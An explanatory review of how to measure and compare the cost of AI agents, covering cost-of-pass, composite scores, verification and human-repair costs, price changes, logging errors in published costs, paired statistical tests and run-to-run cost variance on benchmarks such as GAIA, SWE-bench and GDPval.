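Developers face the same trade-offs when they choose an agent's model, step limit, type of memory and search tools. In August 2025, *Efficient Agents* used cost-of-pass, averaged over the GAIA benchmark, to make these choices one at a time. The table shows four of the six models it tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
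|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.6% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.3% | $0.52 | $0.98 |
| o1 | 52.1% | $1.91 | $3.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | $2.19 | $3.54 |

(GPT-4.1's cost per question is $0.71 elsewhere in the paper, the inconsistency described earlier.)

The small Qwen model had the lowest cost per correct answer (cost-of-pass), but it failed to solve more than four fifths of the questions, including all of the hardest ones. For each component, the researchers therefore chose the option with the lowest cost-of-pass among those that didn't substantially reduce accuracy, which led them to select GPT-4.1. They didn't say how large a loss counted as substantial, although that threshold decided the result.

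The choice is easier to judge by the cost of each extra correct answer. GPT-4.1's extra correct answers over Qwen's cost between $1.39 and $1.91 each, depending on which figure for GPT-4.1's cost is right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra correct answers over GPT-4.1's cost between $17 and $20 each. GPT-4.1 is therefore the best of the four for someone who values a correct answer at, say, $5, and Claude is the best for someone who values it at $50.

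Returns can fall quickly as the step limit rises. Raising the limit from four steps to eight let the agent solve 18 more of the 165 questions, at roughly $1.50 to $3.20 per additional question. Raising it from eight to twelve let the agent solve one more, for about $25, and the researchers chose a limit of eight.

The finished agent also used a simple memory that keeps only past observations and actions, and a wider range of search engines. Each had raised accuracy and lowered cost when tested alone, so neither involved a trade-off. The agent got 51.5% of the questions right at $0.285 per question, compared with 53.3% at $0.398 for OWL, an existing open-source agent. OWL answered three more questions correctly, at an additional cost of about $6.20 for each.

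The abstract reports a 28.4% improvement in cost-of-pass, but 28.4% is the reduction in cost per question. Cost-of-pass fell by 26%, from $0.75 to $0.55, because the new agent was slightly less accurate. (The abstract's figure of $0.228 is also the average for the easiest questions only.)

Components chosen separately may also perform worse together. Accuracy was 53.3% with the default settings, 56.4% with only simple memory added, and 59.4% with only the extra search engines added, but the agent that combined them scored 51.5%. Either the components interfere with each other, the lower step limit hurt more in combination, or some of the individual gains were luck.

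### What a composite score decides

Some researchers combine success and cost into a single score, which makes ranking easy but hides how much extra cost a given gain in success can offset. *CarryOn*, the November 2026 paper on managing an agent's context, uses two such scores, both of which compare an agent with a baseline that keeps its full history.

Let P be the pass rate, and let K be the average of two ratios: the agent's tokens divided by the baseline's, and its model calls divided by the baseline's. The first measure is

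S = 0.8 × P + 0.2 × P / (1 + K)

where higher is better. The second, normalised cost per success, is K multiplied by the baseline's pass rate and divided by the agent's. It equals 1 for the baseline, and lower is better.

The two measures disagree about the model Qwen3.8-27B on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday apps:

| | Full history | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 110 (65.5%) | 142 (84.5%) |
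| Model calls | 1,361 | 3,255 |
| Tokens | 12.7 million | 23.2 million |
| S (higher is better) | 58.9 | 73.1 |
| Normalised cost per success (lower is better) | 1.000 | 1.634 |

CarryOn completed 32 more tasks, using about 59 extra calls and 328,000 extra tokens for each additional task. With the full history, the average success took 12 calls and 115,000 tokens. Whether the additional tasks justify the extra usage depends on their value, which neither formula includes.

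The ranking by S depends on the weight of 0.8 given to the plain pass rate. If that weight were zero, the full history would score 32.7 and CarryOn 27.2. CarryOn moves ahead once the weight exceeds about 0.23. At 0.8, cost has very little influence, because an agent's score is at least 80% of its pass rate however much it spends. Any agent that completed 74% of these tasks would beat the full history's 58.9, even at a million times the cost.

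The paper tests other weights and finds that CarryOn stays ahead on both measures under all of them. These results are averages over three benchmarks and three models, and they don't hold for every combination. In the combination discussed here, the full history has the lower normalised cost per success however tokens and calls are weighted. CarryOn's figure would be 1.42 if only tokens counted and 1.85 if only calls did.

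Neither version is a dollar cost. CarryOn's extra tokens were mostly input, which is usually cheaper than output. If output cost five times as much as input and there were no caching, CarryOn would cost about 21% more per success than the full history, rather than 63%. Caching would probably widen the gap again, because CarryOn reselects the older material in its context at every step, leaving the provider less to reuse.

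With cost measured in dollars and B as the baseline, agent A scores 52.2 on S and agent B scores 45.0. B has the lower cost per success, and A is the better choice only if a completed task is worth more than $5.00. If every price rose a thousandfold, each of A's ten extra completed tasks would cost $5,000, but both scores would stay the same because S uses only the ratio of the two agents' costs.

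## What do checking, human repair and undetected errors add?

A user has to pay to check an agent's results, a cost that benchmarks don't charge to the agent. The user also pays to repair failures and bears the damage from undetected errors. For professional work, these costs can be hundreds of times larger than the model's bill, and including them often favours the more expensive agent.

Checking also costs money in a benchmark. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), language models played the customers and judged the results at an average cost of $0.59 per trial, which the researchers counted separately from the agent's cost.

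### Retrying until a fallible check accepts

Cost-of-pass assumes that the user recognises every success for free. Suppose instead that each run costs c and each check costs v. The agent is right with probability p, and the check accepts a share t of correct results and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt then has a chance of pt + (1 − p)f of being accepted, so a user who retries until the check accepts a result pays on average

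cost per accepted result = (c + v) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Some of the accepted results are wrong. Dividing the same spending by the correct ones gives

cost per accepted correct result = (c + v) / (pt)

In this invented example, a run costs $1. The check costs 10 cents and accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones.

| Pass rate and check | Cost per accepted result | Cost per accepted correct result | Accepted results that are wrong |
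|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, with the check | $1.91 | $2.32 | 17% |
| 20%, with the check | $3.14 | $5.79 | 46% |
| 50%, no check | $1.00 | $2.00 | 50% |

Skipping the check gives the lowest cost on both measures, even though half the results are wrong, because neither formula includes the cost of wrong results. UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of course slides, adds the costs of tools, human review and rework to the cost of the model, then divides the total by the number of results that pass a quality gate. A less strict gate would also lower that figure, so the figure is meaningful only alongside a limit on false acceptances, which the slides also recommend.

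More retries don't make accepted results more reliable, and on a mix of easy and hard tasks they make them less reliable. The agent described earlier has a 90% chance of success on one task and a 10% chance on another. After one attempt at each, 17% of accepted results are wrong on average. If the user retries until the check accepts an answer to each task, 34% are wrong, because most of the extra acceptances are wrong answers to the hard task.

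In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the check, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. With weaker models, more of the passing programs were wrong, and some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free, and for some weak models it was zero, because each attempt can also produce a wrong result that is accepted. On the hard task above, each attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing an accepted correct result and an 18% chance of producing an accepted wrong one, so retrying loses value on average if the penalty for an error is more than about half the value of a correct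 result. The models in the study are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

### How reliable are real checks?

AI reviewers still miss many errors. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches for Django (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong, judging mainly by stricter tests.

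| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost per review, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | $0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | $0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | $0.005 |

These error rates are high partly because the ordinary tests had already caught the more obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

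Such a reviewer can still be useful. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong by the stricter ones. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers rejected about 9% of correct patches. If that rate holds for Opus 5.5 at high effort, its review would cut the share of wrong patches from 17% to about 9%, but it would reject roughly four correct patches for every five wrong ones. Those unnecessary rejections could easily cost more than the reviews, at nine cents each.

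A patch that passes the tests may also not be good enough for the user. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests. This estimate includes a large adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had adopted.

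If half of an agent's successes are unusable, each usable patch costs twice the benchmark's cost per success, not counting the maintainer's time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for normal use, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback and some patches were rejected only for code quality.

Checking an attempt can also cost less when there are several attempts at the same task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), writing a list of criteria for a software task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 24.5 cents, and grading each patch against the list cost another 0.3 cents. Checking one patch therefore costs about 25 cents, but checking 16 patches for the same task costs about 29 cents, or less than 2 cents each.

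A critic's feedback also causes more work for the agent. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested AI critics on Terminal-Bench. With one critic and one round of review, the agent solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per trial. With one critic and four rounds, it solved 66.1% at $0.77, of which the critic accounted for about 14 cents. Running four critics in a single round cost about as much as running one critic for four rounds, but the agent revised its work less often. It solved 65.8% of tasks at a total of $0.62 per trial. At these figures, using one critic for four rounds instead of four critics for one round costs about $50 per extra success.

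### When a person repairs the failures

Suppose a person checks the result of a single attempt and repairs it if it is wrong, at a cost of h. If the check is perfect, the average cost per finished task is

c + v + (1 − p) × h

With invented costs of $10 for checking and $100 for repair, this reverses the ranking of two agents:

| Cost per run | Pass rate | Token cost per success | Cost per finished task |
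|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $2 | $61 |
| $3 | 60% | $5 | $53 |

The more expensive agent costs $2 more per run and avoids one repair in every ten runs, so it is the better choice if a repair costs more than $20. The $20 is again the incremental cost per extra success, and the value of a success is the cost of the repair it avoids.

The value of h is often unknown, but it can exceed the cost of doing the work without AI. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) reports production data from 50 people who fill in fields from documents. Confirming a field that a model had already filled in took 0.3 times as long as filling it in by hand, while correcting one took 1.1 times as long. If the model gets half the fields right, the work takes 0.7 times as long as before, and it saves time as long as more than 12.5% are right. (The researchers classified fields by what the person did, so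 the confirmed fields may include some errors that people missed.)

In *GDPval*, OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to office tasks collected from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, presentations and legal documents. On a set of 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86.

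The paper calculates the cost of trying a model once and redoing the task by hand if the result isn't good enough, and the cost of retrying indefinitely instead. It reports these as ratios to the human cost, which give the following approximate dollar amounts:

| Model | Win rate against the professional | Model's bill per attempt | One attempt, then redo by hand | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
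| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-4o had the lowest model cost per success, about $0.56 compared with $1.95 for GPT-5. But it was the only model that raised the total cost above the $361 for a professional working alone, because its user paid for a review every time and usually had to redo the task anyway. With GPT-5, the model accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the $307 total. Each extra percentage point in the win rate saves $3.61 of human work, almost five times the cost of a GPT-5 attempt.

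The calculation is too harsh on the models in one respect. It assumes that a person redoes every task on which the model's result didn't beat the professional's, yet experts most often rated GPT-5's losing results as acceptable but subpar. The last column is probably too optimistic, because it uses the average win rate for every task and so ignores differences in difficulty. (Patwardhan and colleagues note an effect in the other direction: users may improve their instructions and review faster after the first attempt.)

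The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all its results. With one attempt, GPT-5 saves $54 per task. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic mistake, an average loss of about $3,000 for each would cancel that saving. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the average loss for each missed mistake would have to be about $30,000.

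*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, leaves out the cost of review. It tests open models on the same 220 tasks and includes the cost of processors and memory for every run, including failed ones. The best model, GLM 5.2, produced work worth an average of $74.19 per task and cost $1.92 to run, for a net value of $72.27. Having a person review each result, at GDPval's average of $86, would turn this into a loss of about $14 per task. The average review might cost less here, because *Joules-to-GDP* weights occupations by their share of the economy.

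### Putting a price on errors and delay

With an imperfect check, the user pays to repair only the failures that the check catches. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the cost of redoing failed work by the probability of detecting the failure. A careless check can therefore make an agent look cheaper. If the $10 check in the repair example missed 40% of failures, the cost per finished task with the $1 agent would fall from $61 to $41, but 20% of the finished tasks would be wrong.

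To include these errors, let e be the cost of an undetected one. The average cost per task is then

c + v + [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] × h + (1 − p)f × e

The expression in square brackets is the share of results that the check rejects, including correct ones. In the example, the check misses 40% of failures, which saves money only if an undetected error costs less than the $100 repair.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call e the price of error, meaning what a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They add a price of latency for each second of waiting and a price of abstention for each question the system declines to answer. The best model has the lowest total of its own cost and these three charges.

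They estimate the price of error for a medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They assume that the average payout is $500,000, that one in 100,000 diagnoses leads to a lawsuit, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and that 1% of diagnoses are wrong. A diagnostic error then costs the defendant an average of $500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100), or about $333, in payouts. The harm to patients could be much greater, since most errors never lead to a lawsuit.

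Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. When waiting time was given no cost, the reasoning models were the better choice on average if a mistake cost more than $0.20. The paper's abstract and conclusion give this threshold as $0.01, but its main analysis gives $0.20. If a worker loses five minutes to a mistake, that time is worth more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

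Counting the cost of delay greatly raises the cost per mistake above which reasoning models are the better choice. They were generally better above $10 per mistake when waiting cost up to $5 a minute, and above $100 when it cost $10 a minute. All these thresholds are for older models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, so they don't apply to the models of late 2026.

In a second experiment, a small model answered first and passed the question to a large one if its confidence was low. With no charge for waiting, using the large model alone was usually better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which remained better than using the large model alone even at $10,000 per mistake. Llama 3.1 405B was no more accurate than the other small models, but its confidence was a better indicator of whether its answer was wrong.

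In a company, the person who checks the agent's work may not be the one who pays for its errors. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes fining employees who approve defective work. In its model, employees choose the right amount of checking if the expected fine equals the damage. If a defect does $200 of damage and audits find one in ten such defects, the fine would have to be $2,000. This assumes that employees can pay such a fine and don't mind the risk.

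Xu and colleagues also simulated supervisors with language models. Telling the supervisors to get correct results at low cost, rather than to use as many tokens as possible, cut token use on SWE-bench Verified by 55% and hardly changed the success rate (48.2% compared with 48.8%). But on the hard tasks, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 25.0%, probably because the supervisors accepted results too early.

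### Tools, computing environments and waiting time

Tool fees add to the cost of a run. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a charge for each web search and page visit to the token cost. At the paper's price of $0.50 per thousand searches, 100 searches add 5 cents. One benchmark in the study uses a local document collection, so its tool cost is zero, but a user who ran the same agent on the live web would pay for each search.

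The computing environment can cost far more. Agents usually run commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer that a cloud provider rents out by time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used public price lists to estimate the cost per request of ten agent applications. Sandboxes and search made up most of the cost in applications that relied heavily on tools. For Pi-AutoR, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments, the sandbox was over 99% of the cost because it used expensive graphics processors.

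Sandbox charges also continue while the agent waits for the model, so a slow model can raise the bill even if its tokens are cheap. Most of the applications used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the sandbox would have been a smaller share of the total with a model whose tokens were more expensive.

Published costs often leave these charges out. For example, the nine-cent figure for a review by Claude Opus 5.5 excludes the cost of the cloud computers the reviewer ran on, because Shen and colleagues didn't record that cost separately for each study.

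Waiting time also depends on tools and start-up. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on 144 software tasks. The model's reasoning took 40% to 45% of the time, tools took 13% to 24%, and starting the sandbox and the agent took 31% to 48%. An instant model would therefore have cut the wait by less than half. Start-up would probably take less time on a service that keeps sandboxes ready.

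The average task took 5.8 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.8 minutes with GLM-4.7-Flash. At $60 an hour, a person who did nothing but wait would cost $5.80 per attempt with Haiku and $10.80 with GLM. Reviewing the result can take much longer than waiting for it. In GDPval, GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, while the human review took almost two hours.

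## How far can published cost figures be trusted?

Most published cost figures match the token logs behind them, but a few are five or ten times too high. An accurate figure can also mislead, because prices change, repeated runs differ, and many benchmarks are too small to show whether a more expensive agent really succeeds more often.

### Rebuilding costs from the logs

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) checked the costs published on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They extracted 58,197 single-run records from its public logs and recalculated the costs by applying one standard price list to the tokens. They could compare the published and recalculated costs for 333 benchmark executions. The median ratio between the two was 1.00, but the 95th percentile was 5.00 and the maximum was 11.7.

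In the worst case, the published cost was $489.29 and the rebuilt cost was $41.76. The token totals suggest the logs counted cached tokens twice. A second run was listed at $1,789.67 but came to $180.13 when rebuilt. The same configuration had run about five hours earlier with similar token use but a very different published cost, which also points to an accounting error.

The earlier 30-call run shows how such a mistake can grow so large. If a program added the 1.1 million cached tokens to an input total that already included them, then charged the ordinary price for everything, the run would appear to cost $7.04 instead of $0.81.

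Papers can let readers recalculate their costs by publishing the number of uncached, cache-write, cache-read and output tokens for each run. Srinivasan and Menzies subtracted both cache reads and cache writes from the total input before applying the ordinary price. This avoids charging twice for cache writes, which the formula used by Bai and colleagues may do.

Rebuilt costs also have errors. The logs of 42 executions had no usable token records. Where a log showed cache use only for a whole execution, Srinivasan and Menzies divided it among the tasks in proportion to each task's prompt tokens. Logging software can also cause errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports finding critical bugs in its logging software and helping to fix them.

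The best check on a calculated cost is the bill. Moon compared the calculated cost of the main experiment with the change in the account balances, and the two matched to the cent. This isn't possible on a flat-rate plan, which has no bill for each run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead compared its estimates with the provider's quota meter, and they agreed to within about 2%. Some Claude Code runs had stopped before reporting their usage, so the researchers calculated the cost of those runs from the request log. For runs that had reported a cost, this method came within ten cents of the reported figure.

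### Why a dollar figure needs a date

Old prices caused most of the fivefold errors. The published costs for sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 assumed $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Srinivasan and Menzies used the later prices of $2 and $8. Some of these runs took place after the price cut, but their costs were still based on the old prices.

The date of the price cut depends on the seller. Willison (2025) reported it on 10 June 2025, but Microsoft (2025) applied the new price on its Azure service from 1 June, so the correct price for the same tokens could differ between sellers for nine days.

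Prices changed just as abruptly in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna's June prices as $1 for input, $6 for output and $0.10 for cache reads. On 30 July, OpenAI cut all three by 80%. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% that day and left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. A cost comparison of the three models from mid-July was out of date by August, although the models hadn't changed.

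Prices can also rise. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese price tracker that cites Google's price page, reported that the standard prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were scheduled to double on 1 December 2026.

Prices change far more often for open-weight models, which any company can host. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, for 90 days from August to November. It counted 732 price changes, 97% of them for open-weight models, and the median change was 21%. But 76% of the models kept the same price throughout.

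A report should therefore give the price of each token type, the date, the seller and the exact model version. If all prices change by the same factor, as Luna's did, a reader can multiply the old cost by that factor. Otherwise, the reader also needs the token count for each type. The model version matters because *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice.

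### Is the more expensive agent really better?

On the leaderboard's small SWE-bench set, the most successful agent cost $170.78. Another agent cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies could compare. At face value, each extra success cost about $19.50, but Srinivasan and Menzies found that the difference in successes could be due to chance.

They used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail, because those tasks don't show which agent is better. If the two agents are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. When all m of these tasks favour the same agent, the probability of such a one-sided result is

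p = 2 × (1/2)^m

If two agents get different results on only five tasks and one agent wins all five, the p-value is 6.3%. With six tasks, it is 3.1%. The usual threshold is 5%, so an agent has to win at least six tasks even if the other wins none. If the other agent wins some too, the gap has to be larger. The smallest gap that can pass the test on this 48-task benchmark is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points.

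A larger gap can also arise by chance, because agents usually solve different tasks. In the earlier example, agent A solved 30 tasks that B failed, and B solved 20 that A failed. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. The figure of $5.00 per extra success therefore depends on a ten-task advantage that might be due to chance.

Srinivasan and Menzies also made the threshold stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. The 34 executions on the SWE-bench set form 561 pairs, so a 5% threshold could produce about 28 false differences even if all the agents were equally good.

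Each step along the accuracy-cost frontier goes from one agent to the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, the test couldn't distinguish the two agents' success rates in 27 of 35 steps.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest gap that can pass | Gap needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
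| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| USACO | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |

The last two columns do not include the correction for multiple comparisons, so the real requirements are higher. On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have met the requirement.

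Neighbouring agents on a frontier often have similar success rates, which makes the count of 27 less surprising. On the SWE-bench set, the test left 40% of all pairs unresolved, compared with three of the four frontier steps.

Agents in an unresolved pair are not necessarily equal. Srinivasan and Menzies could say with reasonable confidence that the two success rates were within 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs on the SWE-bench set. A seven-task lead is also still the best available estimate of the difference. Someone who values a repaired bug at $1,000 could sensibly choose the $170.78 agent anyway, while someone who values it at $25 should want more evidence first.

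The direct remedy is to use more tasks. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest gap that could pass a paired test would be 1.2 points. Benchmarks should also publish each task's result, because totals alone aren't enough to run that test.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Published estimates of the variation between runs range from 1.34 to 30 times, but most of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

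| Study | Runs per group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, abstract | 4 | Most extreme ratio between two runs of the same task | 30 |
| Bai and colleagues, main result | 4 | Average ratio of the most to the least expensive run | About 2 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | 10 | Typical ratio of the most to the least expensive run | About 2.5 |
| *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* | 15 | Typical distance of a run from the average | 1.34 |

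The third row comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, in which Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code ten times on each version of 33 programming tasks and counted input tokens. The ratio between the highest and lowest result tends to grow with the number of runs, since each additional run can set a new extreme. Ten runs should therefore give a higher ratio than four, even if the agents are equally consistent.

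The 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which expresses spread as a multiplying factor and doesn't grow systematically with the number of runs. If a task typically costs $1.00, about two thirds of runs should cost between $0.75 and $1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the least expensive, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. The studies therefore agree quite well.

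The factor of 30 is the largest among 4,000 groups of four runs (eight models on 500 tasks). If every group had a spread of 1.34, the largest ratio would be only about five or six, so some tasks must vary much more than the typical one. The factor of 30 is useful for deciding whether to set a spending cap, but of little use for predicting an ordinary run.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* also tested whether a task's description affects its cost. Kimi K3 attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified with 12 different descriptions, at three levels of reasoning effort and with 15 repeats, or 2,700 runs in total. Cutting a full description to a short account of what the user wants raised the average cost by 29.7% (90% interval, 5% to 59%), and the increase ranged from 13% to 115% across tasks. A published cost therefore depends partly on the wording of the benchmark's tasks, so cost reports should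 include the full prompt.

No description made the cost more predictable. The spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost, so cheaper settings varied about as much in percentage terms as expensive ones.

Predicting the cost of a new task from four other tasks gave a median error of 161%. A single low-effort trial run on the new task, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. To be 90% sure of covering the true cost, a user would still have to budget 1.9 times the prediction. These results come from only five tasks and one model.

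Over a whole benchmark, much of the variation cancels out. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents three times each on two sets of tasks. The table shows three of the eight combinations, with the cost per success calculated from the other columns.

| Agent and tasks | Pass rates | Cost per task | Cost per success |
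|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 200 Verified tasks | 74.0%, 75.5%, 75.5% | $0.60, $0.53, $0.52 | $0.81, $0.70, $0.68 |
| Mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax-M3, 200 Verified tasks | 78.0%, 71.5%, 76.0% | $0.46, $0.44, $0.48 | $0.59, $0.62, $0.63 |
| Mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax-M3, 100 Pro tasks | 60%, 64%, 56% | $0.86, $0.85, $0.90 | $1.43, $1.33, $1.60 |

Across all eight combinations, the standard deviation of cost per task was between 2.4% and 8.4% of the average. Cost per success usually varied more, because the pass rate varied too. In the last row, the standard deviation was 2.7% for cost per task but 9.3% for cost per success.

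Claude Code's first execution on the Verified tasks cost about 15% more than the other two. If each run's cost varied independently by about 30%, the average over 200 tasks should vary by only 2% or 3%. Something that affects many runs at once, such as how often the provider's cache expires, might explain the difference, but three executions are too few to be sure.

Hu and colleagues used these results to decide which savings to believe. For Claude Code on the Verified tasks, a single new execution has to differ from the average of the three old ones by at least 15.9% for the saving to be credible. Their largest saving for any agent, 41.7%, is far above that threshold, but a 10% saving would not be convincing.

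Cost can vary between runs that produce the same results. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), three runs solved the same problems at an average cost of $969.80, with a standard deviation of $89.50.

### Putting an interval around cost per success

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in cost per success. A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the benchmark contains. It adds up the costs and successes from every run of each task it draws, then divides the total cost by the number of successes. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these ratios form a 95% confidence interval.

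Resampling runs to estimate a confidence interval has to keep each run's cost paired with its outcome, because failed runs often cost more. It also has to draw whole tasks rather than separate runs, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Moon's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 with the default setting was correct in 137 of 150 attempts, five at each of 30 problems. Resampling whole problems gives an interval of 81.3% to 98.7% for the success rate. Treating the 150 attempts as independent would give about 87% to 96%, which is about half as wide.

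Agent A's cost per success is $1.83, with an interval of roughly $1.40 to $2.50, and agent B's is $1.20, with an interval of roughly $1.05 to $1.40. The intervals almost touch, but the better test is to repeatedly draw the same tasks for both agents and calculate the difference in cost per success each time. B is then cheaper by roughly $0.10 to $1.20, so it probably does cost less per success, even though 100 tasks are too few to tell whether A solves more.

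### Means, medians and expensive runs

The mean cost per run is the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the expected total. The median is better for describing the cost a user will usually see, and the most expensive runs are better for describing how high the cost can go.

The median and mean cost per answer can differ a lot. When Claude Fable 5 answered the 30 problems in Moon's study, the median was 10.5 cents, the mean was 21.6 cents and the 95th percentile was 73 cents. The most expensive answer cost $1.99, almost a third of the total. Someone who used the median to budget for 1,000 similar questions would set aside $105, but the expected bill is $216.

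Trivedi and Schmitt removed the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% above or below the median for the same task. This makes it easier to compare two versions of a program, but it would be a poor way to forecast a bill, because users pay for unusually expensive runs too.

A small sample may also contain none of the rare, very expensive runs, so Moon decided in advance not to report a 99th percentile from fewer than 100 problems.

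### What if there are no successes?

Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of solving a task and each run costs $1. The true cost per success is $4.00, but four runs can give very different estimates:

| Successes in four runs | Probability | Estimated cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Infinite |
| 1 | 42% | $4.00 |
| 2 | 21% | $2.00 |
| 3 | 5% | $1.33 |
| 4 | 0.4% | $1.00 |

Leaving out the infinite estimates keeps only the luckier samples, whose estimates average $3.18, about 20% too low. Pooling the runs of many tasks avoids most infinite results.

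An agent with no successes can still have a useful lower limit on its cost. If the probability of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher success rate is unlikely. With an average cost of C per run, the cost per success is then probably at least

C / (3/n) = nC / 3

which is the total spending divided by three. An agent that has spent $30 without a success therefore probably costs at least $10 per success. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the average cost is accurate. With very few runs the approximation is too low: for four $1 runs it gives $1.33, while the exact limit is $1.90.

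The bootstrap fails in this case, because it can only repeat outcomes that are in the data. In one of Moon's measurements, an event didn't occur in any of 30 calls. The bootstrap would give an interval from 0% to 0%, but an exact calculation allows a true rate of up to 11.6%. (This is higher than 3/30, or 10%, because the exact interval is two-sided.)

### Failures and stopping limits

A report should list failures by kind, because they can have different causes and remedies. For example, a wrong answer may call for a better model, while an answer cut off by the output limit may only need a higher limit. Moon used five categories: correct, wrong, no answer because the model reached its output limit, no answer for another reason, and provider failure.

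Moon also saved each raw response before extracting the answer, so that a fault in the analysis program couldn't cause a paid response to be recorded as a provider failure. For 54 requests that ended in errors, Moon left the cost blank instead of entering zero, because an interrupted request can still cost money. The provider charged 0.76 cents for one of them.

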